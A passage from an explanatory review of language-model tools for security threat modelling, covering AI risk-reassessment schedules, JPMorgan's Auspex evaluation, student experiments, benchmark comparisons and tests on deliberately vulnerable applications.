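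This is the considered opinion of a small group, and nobody has tested it by comparing developers who follow different schedules. It also assumes that the right people will see the evidence, but no single organisation normally has all the useful sources, which include threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use a model. Jackson and colleagues accept that tracking depends on who has access to the information and who has the mandate and resources to act on it.

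### The case for fixed dates

Fixed deadlines for reassessment are easier to audit than triggers based on events. Anyone can check whether Anthropic published a risk report within six months of the last one. To check whether it should have published an analysis in between, an outsider would need to know what its unreleased models can do. GovAI finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, so a regulator would often struggle to prove that a company had missed an event that required reassessment.

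A scheduled reassessment also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, or wanting to. A developer about to release a product has a commercial reason to decide that an improvement is not "significant" or that a near miss was not serious. Even a busy team acting in good faith can easily put off a question that has no deadline. Predictability has some value too. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the Code's drafting favour revising the Code itself at regular intervals, such as every two years, for that reason.

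However, a fixed date for reassessment can come too late. Anthropic's reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later, so readers could be relying on seven-month-old information. A deeper concern is that AI may speed up AI research. For this reason, Shah and colleagues assume no limit on progress per month, although they do assume that abilities will not jump far ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If research does speed up, abilities could change far more in six months than they do now. Unlike a calendar, a measure tied to inputs, such as the old multiples of compute, would then bring the tests forward automatically. Even this depends on abilities growing smoothly, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that they might change suddenly with scale.

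Scheduling reassessments more often is not an easy solution, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule, which required comprehensive testing each time. Developers could instead be required to check their recorded assumptions and the state of their safeguards on fixed dates, and to repeat only the assessments that depend on an assumption or safeguard that has failed. This would take much less work than a full reassessment, and it might have revealed the missing filters sooner.

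Developers would still have to reassess their models when certain events occur between those dates, and the AI Office can now ask about those events. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A small change to the Code would make such questions easier to ask. If a company skips its six-monthly report because nothing has changed, it could be required to send a signed page saying so, naming who checked and what they looked at.

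## JPMorgan experts judge threat models drafted by a language model

A company with hundreds of systems, or with threat models that need frequent revision, has reason to let a language model write the first draft. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that does this at the bank JPMorgan Chase in *Auspex*. They reviewed five similar tools and found no sign that anyone had asked working threat modellers whether those tools were useful. They then asked eight of the bank's threat modellers to judge their own tool's drafts.

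### From a diagram to a list of threats

Auspex accepts a diagram, a written description or an entry from the company's records of its systems. If the company with the office assistant gave it the data flow diagram, Auspex would send the language model a series of prompts, which are written instructions for what to produce.

1. The first prompt contains the diagram and asks for a full description of the architecture, including entry points, data flows, security boundaries and outside dependencies.
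2. The second contains that description and asks for a shorter, more specific version.
3. The third contains both texts and asks for the features that matter most to the analysis.
4. The fourth contains all three and asks which components the threat model must include.
5. The fifth combines the four texts into a "solution description", which completes the first stage.
6. The user chooses a role for the model, such as experienced threat modeller or cloud security analyst. The prompt for that role contains the solution description and asks for a list of threats.
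7. Two more prompts, run separately, label each threat. One assigns the STRIDE categories, and the other assigns the properties at stake: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The second stage produces a table with one row per threat, which Crossman and colleagues call a threat matrix. A threat can have several labels of each kind. The hostile email to the office assistant, for example, might get one property (confidentiality) and three STRIDE categories (tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege). Auspex can add columns for countermeasures and for techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, but the evaluation covered only the threats and these two kinds of label.

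Because each prompt contains the earlier answers, an early mistake can affect everything after it. If the first description of the office assistant doesn't mention that strangers can send mail to the store, the list of threats may omit the hostile email. Users can read and edit the text between steps, and the first description is probably the most useful one to check.

The prompts also contain the working knowledge of the bank's threat modellers, which Crossman and colleagues call "tradecraft". The modellers supplied their policies and procedures and explained how they reason from day to day. The prompts for labelling threats include glossaries from financial and government bodies. The bank has published only simplified versions of the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The evaluation did not test the same model with a plain one-line request, which would have shown how much the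 tradecraft adds. When they published, Crossman and colleagues were still comparing Auspex with STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool with much briefer prompts.

### How other tools do the same job

Most tools that draft threat models have to take in a description of the system, add security knowledge, list threats and filter out the bad ones. Auspex puts the security knowledge in its prompts and leaves the filtering to the user.

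Another common way to give the model knowledge is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, much as the office assistant does with company mail. Crossman and colleagues review a tool by Elsharef and others that searches a system's design documents to explain how the system works and the US National Vulnerability Database to suggest what could go wrong. Dropzone AI's *Scaling threat modeling with AI copilots* reports that one team found retrieval far more effective than very large prompts, especially as its document collection grew. The team also got better results when it first converted complex diagrams into structured text, although this took extra preparation.

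Some tools, such as PILLAR for privacy threats, add an automatic check. PILLAR can prompt a model to decide whether each threat on a prepared list applies to the system and explain why. It can also have several agents with different points of view discuss a threat for a few rounds before another model decides. Such a check may remove many false threats, but it will not find missing threats if it only accepts or rejects those on the list.

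Newer products also start from the program itself. AWS (2026) offers a preview of an agent that reads design documents or source code and drafts a threat model under the six STRIDE headings. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* ranks the options by effort, from chatting with an ordinary chatbot to maintaining one's own product. Shostack, who advises a company that sells threat modelling tools, expects a tested set of prompts to do much better than casual chatting. Testing matters because changes in wording too small for a person to notice can change a model's answer considerably.

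### What the eight experts thought

Each expert judged the draft for a real banking system that they had already analysed by hand, so they were well placed to spot mistakes. The systems were of average size and complexity for the bank and were chosen partly based on which experts volunteered. Auspex worked only from each system's architecture diagram, using GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It listed 28 to 35 threats per system, 246 in all.

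The experts agreed that the threats were clearly described, and mostly agreed that Auspex improved the experience of threat modelling when used with human expertise. They then rated how strongly they agreed that each threat was realistic, and separately said whether it was a false positive, meaning not an actual threat or not possible.

| Is the threat realistic? | False positive | Not a false positive | Total |
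|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Disagree | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Neutral | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Agree | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| Strongly agree | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 85 | 161 | 246 |

Precision was 161/246, or 0.65, by the experts' second answer. The mostly novice teams at the self-driving firm did slightly better, though other people marked their threats, using different rules. This is a respectable result for a draft made from a single picture, but a reader without the experts' knowledge would have had to find the 85 false threats.

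Some of the rejected threats came from one system, a platform for other applications. Auspex was not really designed to analyse such platforms, and this system's ratings were the main outlier. But it had at most 35 threats, so even if its expert had rejected all of them, the other seven experts would still have rejected 50 of 211, or nearly a quarter.

In 16 cases an expert agreed that a threat was realistic and also called it a false positive. Perhaps banks face these threats in general, but an existing control made them impossible in this system. Architecture diagrams often omit such controls, so a better model working from the same diagram might make the same mistake.

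The experts could also correct the labels. Crossman and colleagues measured the corrections with Hamming loss, here the share of yes-or-no labelling decisions that the expert changed. It was zero for seven of the eight systems. For the eighth, it was 0.03 for the three security properties and 0.23 for STRIDE. STRIDE has six possible labels per threat, so the expert changed an average of about 1.4 per threat.

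Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts saw little or no need to change the labels. It seems at least as likely that most of them did not examine the labels closely. Seven people accepted all nine labelling decisions on each of more than 200 threats, at least 50 of which they had rejected as false. STRIDE labels are easy to dispute, as the hostile email shows, and the one expert who corrected any labels made many corrections. The experts were clearly reading the threats themselves, since they rejected so many.

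### The threats that nobody counted

The evaluation did not measure recall, the share of a system's real threats that the draft included. Each system already had a manual threat model, but Crossman and colleagues did not compare the drafts against these because the bank's experts do not follow a standard format. A draft could include only five of the 20 serious threats in a manual model, add 25 minor ones, and still get excellent ratings if all 30 were realistic. Experts who are asked about the listed threats have no particular reason to mention missing ones.

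Even without a standard format, each expert could have checked whether the draft contained each threat in their own manual model. This would have been a rough and partial remedy, since the manual models surely had gaps too, but it would have shown whether the draft missed any threats the bank already knew about.

Two other limitations are less serious. Only one expert judged each system, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The experts were also volunteers judging a tool that their own employer had built. This may have made them more lenient, but probably not by much, since they made 85 rejections.

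### Telling real threats from invented ones

Many reviewers will know their systems less thoroughly than the bank's experts did. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, set out to test what helps such reviewers judge a threat. The paper is a registered report, so they published the design before collecting the main data. It includes a pilot with 41 master's students, about half of them new to secure design, who first had four and a half hours of training.

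Each student read about two ordinary tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and starting a pod on Kubernetes. Each task came with ten threats, five real and five invented, and the student had to pick out the real ones. One invented threat was that an attacker with no account or privileges could put code into the repository. This threat is false in the answer key because GitHub's branch protection rules prevent it, but that assumes the repository's owner has set up those rules.

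Some students also had a data flow diagram, some had access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had both and some had neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported averages.

| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Invented threats accepted, of 10 | Correct verdicts, of 20 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 | 0.70 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 0.63 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 0.67 |
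| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 0.52 |

A student who accepted all 20 threats would get 10 right, and students with both the diagram and the model did barely better than that. Among students without a diagram, those with access to the model accepted two more real threats and 1.6 more invented ones than those without it, for almost no net gain. Among students with a diagram, those with the model accepted 2.1 more real threats and 3.9 more invented ones. The model seems to have made students more willing to accept threats without making them better at telling real ones from invented ones.

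All 21 students who had the model accepted its first answer. Only two had hands-on security experience. After the GitHub task, 10 of the 21 agreed that the model had been useful, and 14 agreed after the Kubernetes task.

With about ten students in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance. Mbaka and Tuma report no strong relationship between having a diagram and recognising real threats. Their test gave a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the averages suggest that the diagram made students slightly worse at recognising them.

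They planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners, which would have been much more informative, but no results seem to have appeared. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) reports a related experiment, without a language model, in which 98 students in two countries judged a mixture of real and fabricated threats. The data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well students judged the threats when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The students nevertheless considered data flow diagrams more useful when a sequence diagram was present, which suggests that reviewers' opinions are a poor measure of whether something helped them.

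GPT-3.5 Turbo also dates from 2023, and a current model would probably give far better advice about GitHub, so the pilot can't be used to estimate how many invented threats people would accept today. But the students' habit of taking the first answer does not depend on the model being weak. As models improve, that habit will do less damage on average, but reviewers will also see fewer obvious mistakes to make them cautious.

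### A convincing draft and an untrained reader

The problem persists in newer models. In May 2026, Shostack criticised a chatbot's answer in *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The prompt, from a magazine article on GPT-5.4, asked the model to audit some code and provide a threat model. The answer, which Shostack attributes to Claude, began with assets at risk and likely attackers. He calls it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

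His best objection concerns the list of assets. The list includes a database of users, which an attacker might want. It also includes the integrity of the application "through unsafe object deserialization", a flaw in how the program rebuilds objects from stored data, which can let an attacker run code. The second entry combines something worth protecting with one way of attacking it. A developer could easily fix that flaw, cross off the entry and never ask how else someone might take over the application.

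His further objection, that the answer starts from assets and attackers instead of the four questions, is less persuasive. The car industry's standard identifies assets early, and eSTRIDE got good results by doing so. The answer's summary also listed specific flaws that a developer could act on at once, including passwords in the code and an SQL injection. The answer may therefore have been quite useful as a code review, despite its faults as a threat model.

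Shostack had seen how readers react to such drafts when he taught a course on threat modelling with language models. One student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*. Some drafts ran to more than 50 pages, and nobody wanted to review them. After looking at one draft properly, a participant said, "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!" *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, on the same blog, adds that people enjoyed generating drafts so much that no one wanted to stop and evaluate them.

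These are a teacher's anecdotes, and they also advertise the course. But Shostack describes a similar mistake of his own in *Adventures in LLM Coding* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2024). He asked Claude 3 to write a program and then draw its data flow diagram, which looked right to him. He didn't discover a file that held an access token, which the diagram omitted, until the program's login stopped working. His expertise hadn't helped him notice the omission because everything the diagram did show was correct.

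Readers also need some skill to judge boundaries. In *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a practitioner who writes as xvnpw checked a draft by Gemini 2.5 Pro item by item. The assets and data flows were completely valid, but xvnpw would not have drawn the trust boundaries around internal services the way the draft did. Many beginners could not have made that judgement. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* (Shostack, 2026) explains that the new edition of Shostack's textbook just says "boundary" because some of his learners got stuck on what "trust" meant in "trust boundary".

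### What a draft saves

However, the realistic alternative to a threat model drafted by a language model is often no threat model at all. Shostack himself accepts that a language model might improve a product's security compared with doing nothing or leaving the work to untrained people. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* says the company built its own tool because manual work was a bottleneck, and Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* describes an assistant that lets teams deal with threats as soon as they start designing. Shostack (2026) notes in *Appsec roundup* that the travel company TUI has a similar system for more than 100 teams. A bank with a few dozen experts and thousands of systems can hardly have an expert write each model from scratch.

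None of these accounts includes a measurement of the time saved. Crossman and colleagues state that Auspex takes minutes where manual work takes weeks or months, but they timed neither the experts' reviews nor a comparable manual analysis. The review could easily take longer than the drafting. At the truck maker's pace of five minutes per threat, an expert would need a little over two and a half hours to review the average Auspex draft of 31 threats. Nearly an hour of that would be spent on threats that the expert then rejects. This is still much less than a week, but some of the weeks in a manual process are presumably spent arranging meetings and waiting for answers, which a faster draft would not shorten.

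Who gains most is also uncertain. Dropzone AI reports that developers found its team's drafts a good enough baseline to review and refine, while security engineers needed something better. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, which tried one-agent and two-agent workflows, likewise found that drafts speed up the work but lack the depth and reliability of expert models. The drafts therefore need checking, which the teams keenest to use them are least able to do.

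Having a language model draft the threat model may also remove some of the benefit of the exercise. Shostack argues in *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that much of the value comes from people doing the work, for instance when they argue about where a boundary should go and change the design as a result. The New York study, in which people explained their own jobs aloud, is consistent with this. Shostack also repeats advice from Izar Tarandach, another practitioner, to treat a language model as a friend who asks awkward questions and not to let it file threats automatically.

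A company could keep some of that value by having the team spend twenty minutes listing threats before anyone opens the draft. The team might then think of something the draft lacks, which is much less likely once everyone has read 31 confidently worded entries. The company could also follow Mbaka and Tuma and add a few invented threats to each draft, since a reviewer who approves all of them has probably not checked the rest either.

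## Language-model tools compared with human threat modellers

The JPMorgan experts could reject false threats in a draft, but nobody counted the real threats it had missed. Counting those requires a second list of threats to the same system, most obviously one written by human threat modellers. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) tested six tools this way in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They applied the tools to two complex applications with biometric login, such as face recognition, and compared the 56 resulting threat models with four reference sets representing the work of novices and experts.

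The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but their performance was low, particularly at finding the expert-level threats. Prompting and the model's reasoning ability contributed about equally to the differences between tools. The prompting differed in, for example, whether the tool gave the model examples, background knowledge or a role to play. A tool's ranking may therefore change if its developers switch models, even if they keep the same prompts.

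### Matching threats by sentence similarity

Comparing a draft of 30 threats with a human list of 30 means judging 900 pairs, and there were 56 drafts. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore automated the matching with sentence transformers, which are models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

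similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each sentence were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. The evaluator typically sets a threshold and counts every pair that scores above it as describing the same threat.

This can go wrong in both directions. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives some entries that ChatGPT and the open-source tool STRIDE-GPT wrote about a face login. The table pairs two of them with illustrative human entries. A feature vector is the list of numbers that the login program computes from a face, much as a sentence transformer computes one from a sentence.

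| Tool's entry | Human entry | Same threat? |
|---|---|---|
| "Malware or an attacker extracts stored feature vectors" (ChatGPT) | Someone copies the face templates kept on the phone | Yes |
| "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" (STRIDE-GPT) | An insider deletes the log of successful and failed authentication attempts | No |

The first two entries have almost no words in common, but a good sentence transformer should score them as similar because they mean nearly the same thing. The second two share most of their words and could easily pass the threshold, but STRIDE-GPT's entry should not match anything because it is a countermeasure that the tool listed as a threat.

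A lower threshold inflates the tools' scores by accepting more false matches, while a higher one reduces them by discarding true matches. Because the same threshold applies to every tool, these errors probably affect the tools' scores more than their ranking.

They may also affect the result on expert-level threats. Suppose a tool analysing the office assistant writes that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain sensitive data, while an expert writes that a stranger's email could sit in the document store and later steer an answer to an employee. These are arguably the same threat, but the expert's wording is so specific to the system that the similarity score might be low. Some of the weakness on expert threats could therefore come from the matching, and reading a sample of the unmatched expert threats by hand would show how much. The matching seems unlikely to explain the whole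 result, because the Auspex experts also found many entries that did not fit their systems, and they made that judgement without software.

Verreydt and colleagues object more generally that most evaluations rely on precision and recall, which do not measure whether a description is useful. A conventional tool might report only that the user "can be spoofed", while a language model's output might describe how an attacker could show the camera a good photograph or video of the user. Both entries could match the same item on a human list and get the same credit, though only the second gives a developer something to test. They consider a description useful if it identifies the flaw and a remedy, justifies why the threat matters, and fits the system. One of ChatGPT's entries does not fit the system. It warns that attackers might repeatedly try different feature vectors and recommends lockouts,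 which is standard password advice applied to feature vectors.

By mid-2026, STRIDE-GPT could use agents to examine a whole codebase as well as draft threats from a written description, so tests of the older single-prompt version are weak evidence of how well the newer one performs. In July 2026, Francisco, Arima and colleagues presented a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Manus on a real organisation's back-end system, which is at least closer to everyday work than a classroom case.

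### How many threats people find

Threat lists written by people also have gaps. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reported how 57 final-year master's students did with STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing a digital newspaper. They had attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, and had about 50 pages of documentation, a textbook catalogue of threats and roughly ten days to finish.

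On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. One team missed only two threats, while the other nine missed between 22 and 52. Without that team, average recall would have been 0.29. That team had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but across the ten teams the number of correct threats was not related to the size of the diagram or the hours worked.

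The students missed these threats even though they had the catalogue. To build the reference, two of the researchers decided which catalogue entries applied to the newspaper system. They then counted an entry as missed if a team's report contained no example of it. The two markers disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 reported threats, which suggests that the marking was consistent but is weaker evidence that the catalogue was a good standard. A threat had to match a catalogue entry to count as correct, so a team that thought of something new would have lost marks for it.

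The teams missed the most threats in the denial-of-service category, where they overlooked almost three times as many as they found. In the repudiation category, they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The students nevertheless rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had overlooked, and discussions with them at the final exams confirmed this.

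In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, compared with 14 before, and the analyses took almost three times as long.

Mbaka and Tuma's replication, which repeated a different experiment from the newspaper study, provides more recent figures for speed. Working together, each pair found an average of 2.5 correct threats per clock hour using STRIDE by element and 3.57 using it by interaction. Scandariato and colleagues added up each member's hours, so the table halves the replication's figures to make them roughly comparable.

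| Study | Correct threats per person-hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element | about 1.25 | 0.40 | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction | about 1.8 | 0.43 | Not measured |

The 2015 figures leave out the time spent writing the threats up in full. Including it would cut the 1.8 to 0.9. The difference in precision is harder to explain. Mbaka and Tuma's pairs had about two hours and a pass-or-fail mark for taking part, while each newspaper team spent 25 person-hours on work that counted heavily towards their grade. In the experiment that Mbaka and Tuma repeated, 110 students in larger teams had about four hours, and precision was 0.62 by element and 0.58 by interaction. More time and more people may help, although the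 newspaper study found no benefit from extra hours.

A student who finds 1.8 threats an hour would need about 11 hours to find 20, the number that the bank's experts accepted in an average Auspex draft. The comparison is rough because the systems and the markers were different, but Auspex is so much faster that those differences can't account for the gap. It is harder to compare which threats Auspex and the students miss.

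### Using an incomplete list as the standard

Suppose a system has 60 real threats, and a tool lists all 60 and no false ones. A researcher scores it against the list of an average newspaper team, which contains 21 of the real threats and 5 false ones. Only 21 of the tool's entries match, so its measured precision is 21/60, or 0.35, because the scoring counts the other 39 real threats as errors. Its measured recall is 21/26, or 0.81, because the scoring counts the team's 5 false threats as ones the tool missed.

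Another team of students would also do badly on this test. If each team found 36% of the threats, and every threat were equally easy to spot, a second team's list would include only about 36% of the first team's correct threats. The real overlap would be larger, because everyone notices the obvious threats. But a tool that matches 40% of a novice list might be doing as well as another novice. Interpreting a tool's low score requires knowing how well one human list matches another by the same method.

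An expert's threat list should have fewer gaps than a novice's, so the tools' poor result on expert-level threats is more serious than a low score against novices. Even so, experts do not write down every threat. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compared the output of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet with 745 known threats to 24 systems. Some threats the models added were plausible but missing from the list. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* also warns of omissions and disagreements in human reference models, and uses known vulnerabilities as its reference list.

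Lists also don't show what people learn by writing them. Before the four third-year teams used STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues asked them for login requirements, and all four assumed that some form of login existed. After the analysis, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious attempts. Four teams are too few to prove much, but a finished list from a tool might not have had the same effect.

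### Labelling threats that somebody has already found

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by asking a model only which STRIDE categories a known threat belongs to. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, did this with six threats to 5G mobile networks. They tested Perplexity's Sonar, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each model with and without four labelled examples in the prompt, and with and without internet search.

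The test consisted of 36 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of six threats with six categories. The best model got 72% of them right, averaged over the four set-ups. A program that always answered "no" would get 61% (22/36), because only 14 of the correct answers are "yes". The models averaged 63% without examples or search and 71% with both, but one of the examples was nearly the same as a test threat and had the same labels. All five models labelled that test threat perfectly when they had the examples but no search.

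Some of the errors look more like disagreements with the answer key.

| Threat | Labels in the key | What the models tended to answer |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones register with | Information disclosure | Spoofing |
| Someone eavesdrops on a connection inside the network | Information disclosure, spoofing, tampering | Information disclosure |
| A phone gives a false identifier to join a section of the network closed to it | Elevation of privilege | Spoofing |

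The key classifies the first threat by its harm to the phone user, whose private data the attacker learns. But "spoofing" means impersonation, so every model's answer was reasonable. In the second row, the key includes what an attacker might do later with the intercepted traffic. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy count leaving this out as a failure to see second-order threats. Their criticism is fair, since an analyst who stops at the first consequence may choose too weak a defence. The third row shows the clearest mistake, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro included the right category in all four set-ups.

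If the answer key accepted spoofing in the first row and did not require the two later consequences in the second, most models would get three more of the 36 decisions right, a gain of about eight percentage points. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their labels may not be the only valid ones.

A year later, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave the same six threats to eight small open models that a company could run on its own machines. Four were general models from Meta: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two sizes of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion and 1 billion. Three were Tele-it models, versions of Llama that other researchers had trained further on telecoms documents. The eighth was Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 trained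 further on security texts.

They tested each of the eight models with and without labelled examples. Five of the models also have a chat template, the standard formatting around messages to a model, so they tested those with and without it. That makes 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26 configurations, or 52 after running each with and without randomness in word choice.

Without randomness, the best configuration was the general Llama 3.1 with examples and no chat template. It gave 11 of the 14 correct labels and 7 incorrect ones. Its precision was therefore 0.61 and its recall 0.79, which combine into an F1 score:

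2 × 0.61 × 0.79 / (0.61 + 0.79) = 0.69

Its accuracy was 72%, the same as that of the best commercial model in 2025. The two results are not really comparable, because the earlier prompts contained only each threat's name, while the later ones described it. The description of the eavesdropping threat mentions information disclosure, spoofing and tampering, which are the labels in the answer key. The small models still made many mistakes on this easier test.

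Accuracy alone can also be high for a model that gives few usable answers. The smallest Tele-it model, with examples, scored 83%, the highest accuracy of all 26 configurations without randomness, but it gave usable answers for only two of the six threats. Pourhanifeh and colleagues therefore multiplied each F1 score by the share of valid answers, which reduced this model's score from 0.75 to 0.25.

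Extra training on security or telecoms did not reliably help. Cisco's model scored 0.63 at best, lower than the general model it was built from. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones, and examples helped all but the smallest. But with six threats, a single decision changes accuracy by almost three percentage points, and the best score among the 26 configurations is probably partly due to chance.

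Both studies test whether a model can sort attacks that someone else has described into six categories, not whether it can find threats. To find the hostile email in the office assistant, an analyst has to look at a diagram with seven arrows and realise that text from a stranger could direct the model. Classifying the threat afterwards as tampering or elevation of privilege is much easier, and the choice often makes no difference to the defence. A model that mislabels the email may still have warned the team about it, and perfect labelling of known threats doesn't show that a model would have found this one. A poor labelling score is therefore weak evidence against using a model to draft the list of threats, although labelling matters more when a company uses the categories to decide which team handles a threat.

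### Several agents discussing each threat

A group often notices more than one person does, and some researchers have tried to get the same benefit from language models. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) tested this with the privacy tool PILLAR, whose agents play experts on different aspects of privacy (*PILLAR*, 2024).

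The tool follows LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE that covers threats such as linking separate records about one person. LINDDUN reverses the STRIDE category concerned with people denying their actions. It treats being unable to deny an action as a threat, because a whistleblower, for example, may need to deny one. In the card version, LINDDUN GO, people go through a deck of possible threats and discuss whether each applies to their system.

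According to stfbk's *PILLAR Go Evaluation Framework*, the documentation for the test code, the benchmark has three fictional or real applications, each with a description, a database layout and a set of reference answers. A model goes through 33 cards, either as a single agent or as a group of agents with one to three rounds of discussion. The program calculates precision and recall by comparing the model's answers with the reference answers. GPT-4o and a Gemini model separately grade the reasons given, and the researchers check how closely the two graders agree. The code can run models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as local ones.

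Bissoli and colleagues found that discussion can make the results more accurate and more complete, and that models running on a company's own machines can do about as well as those in the cloud. The second finding may matter more in practice, because many companies would rather not send a supplier a description of a system's privacy weaknesses.

The agents choose from a fixed set of cards, as in a labelling task, so "more complete" means only that they recognised more of the applicable cards. The documentation describes the reference answers as "generated or curated", so a language model may have generated some of them. If so, a high score partly measures whether two models agree.

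Discussion also multiplies the work. Six agents give 594 answers for 33 cards over three rounds, while a single agent gives 33. Some of the improvement could come from asking more often, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. The code's comparison of one, two and three rounds can show whether longer discussions help. A stricter comparison would put each card to a single agent 18 times and take the majority answer. If that did as well, discussion between agents would be unnecessary.

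## Language-model tools tested against known weaknesses

Some applications are built with deliberate flaws so that security testers can practise on them, and their makers publish a list of the flaws. Researchers can compare the threats a tool finds with that list instead of with a human's list of threats. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (May 2026), Adamov and colleagues, two of them at Ericsson, used two such applications to compare Microsoft's threat modelling tool with their own language-model tool, ThreMoLIA.

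The first application, AzureGoat, is a blog that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and has seven listed flaws. The second, VulnBank, imitates a bank's website and has 63, ten of them in an AI customer-support feature. Both tools received an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and descriptions of them, but not the list of flaws.

### How the two tools work

Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* describes the company's program, which generates threats from a data flow diagram that an engineer draws and a template that the engineer can edit. The program has applied STRIDE by interaction since its 2014 version, and the same diagram always produces the same threats.

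Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, set out the plan for the other tool, which works in five steps:

1. It collects design documents, diagrams, requirements and any earlier threat models of this system or similar ones.
2. It searches this material, and catalogues such as STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists, for relevant passages.
3. It builds a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and those passages.
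4. A language model, GPT-5 in the May test, writes the threats.
5. It checks the result. The plan was to test the format and content and give the threat model a "health score". In the 2026 version, a language model also removes threats that it judges to be invented.

Under the plan, ThreMoLIA would also redraft the threat model whenever someone adds a component, which would suit changes like adding the mail tool to the office assistant.

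### Results on the two applications

An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let an attacker exploit it.

| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, basic input | 46 of 63 | 73% |
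| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the last two combined | 58 of 63 | 92% |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best set-ups found them all. Microsoft's tool can list only the threats in its template, so a team could probably close some of this gap by adding AI threats to the template. But the AI flaws account for only ten of the 23-flaw difference between the two tools' best results. On the other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA still leads by 48 to 35.

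The rule-based tool did well on conventional problems, finding every session-management and client-side flaw in VulnBank. The flaws it missed in AzureGoat included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. VulnBank's list classes cross-site scripting as a client-side flaw, so the tool apparently found it in VulnBank but not in AzureGoat. The likely reason is that the two applications' diagrams differed, since the tool had no other input.

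### What the list of flaws rewards

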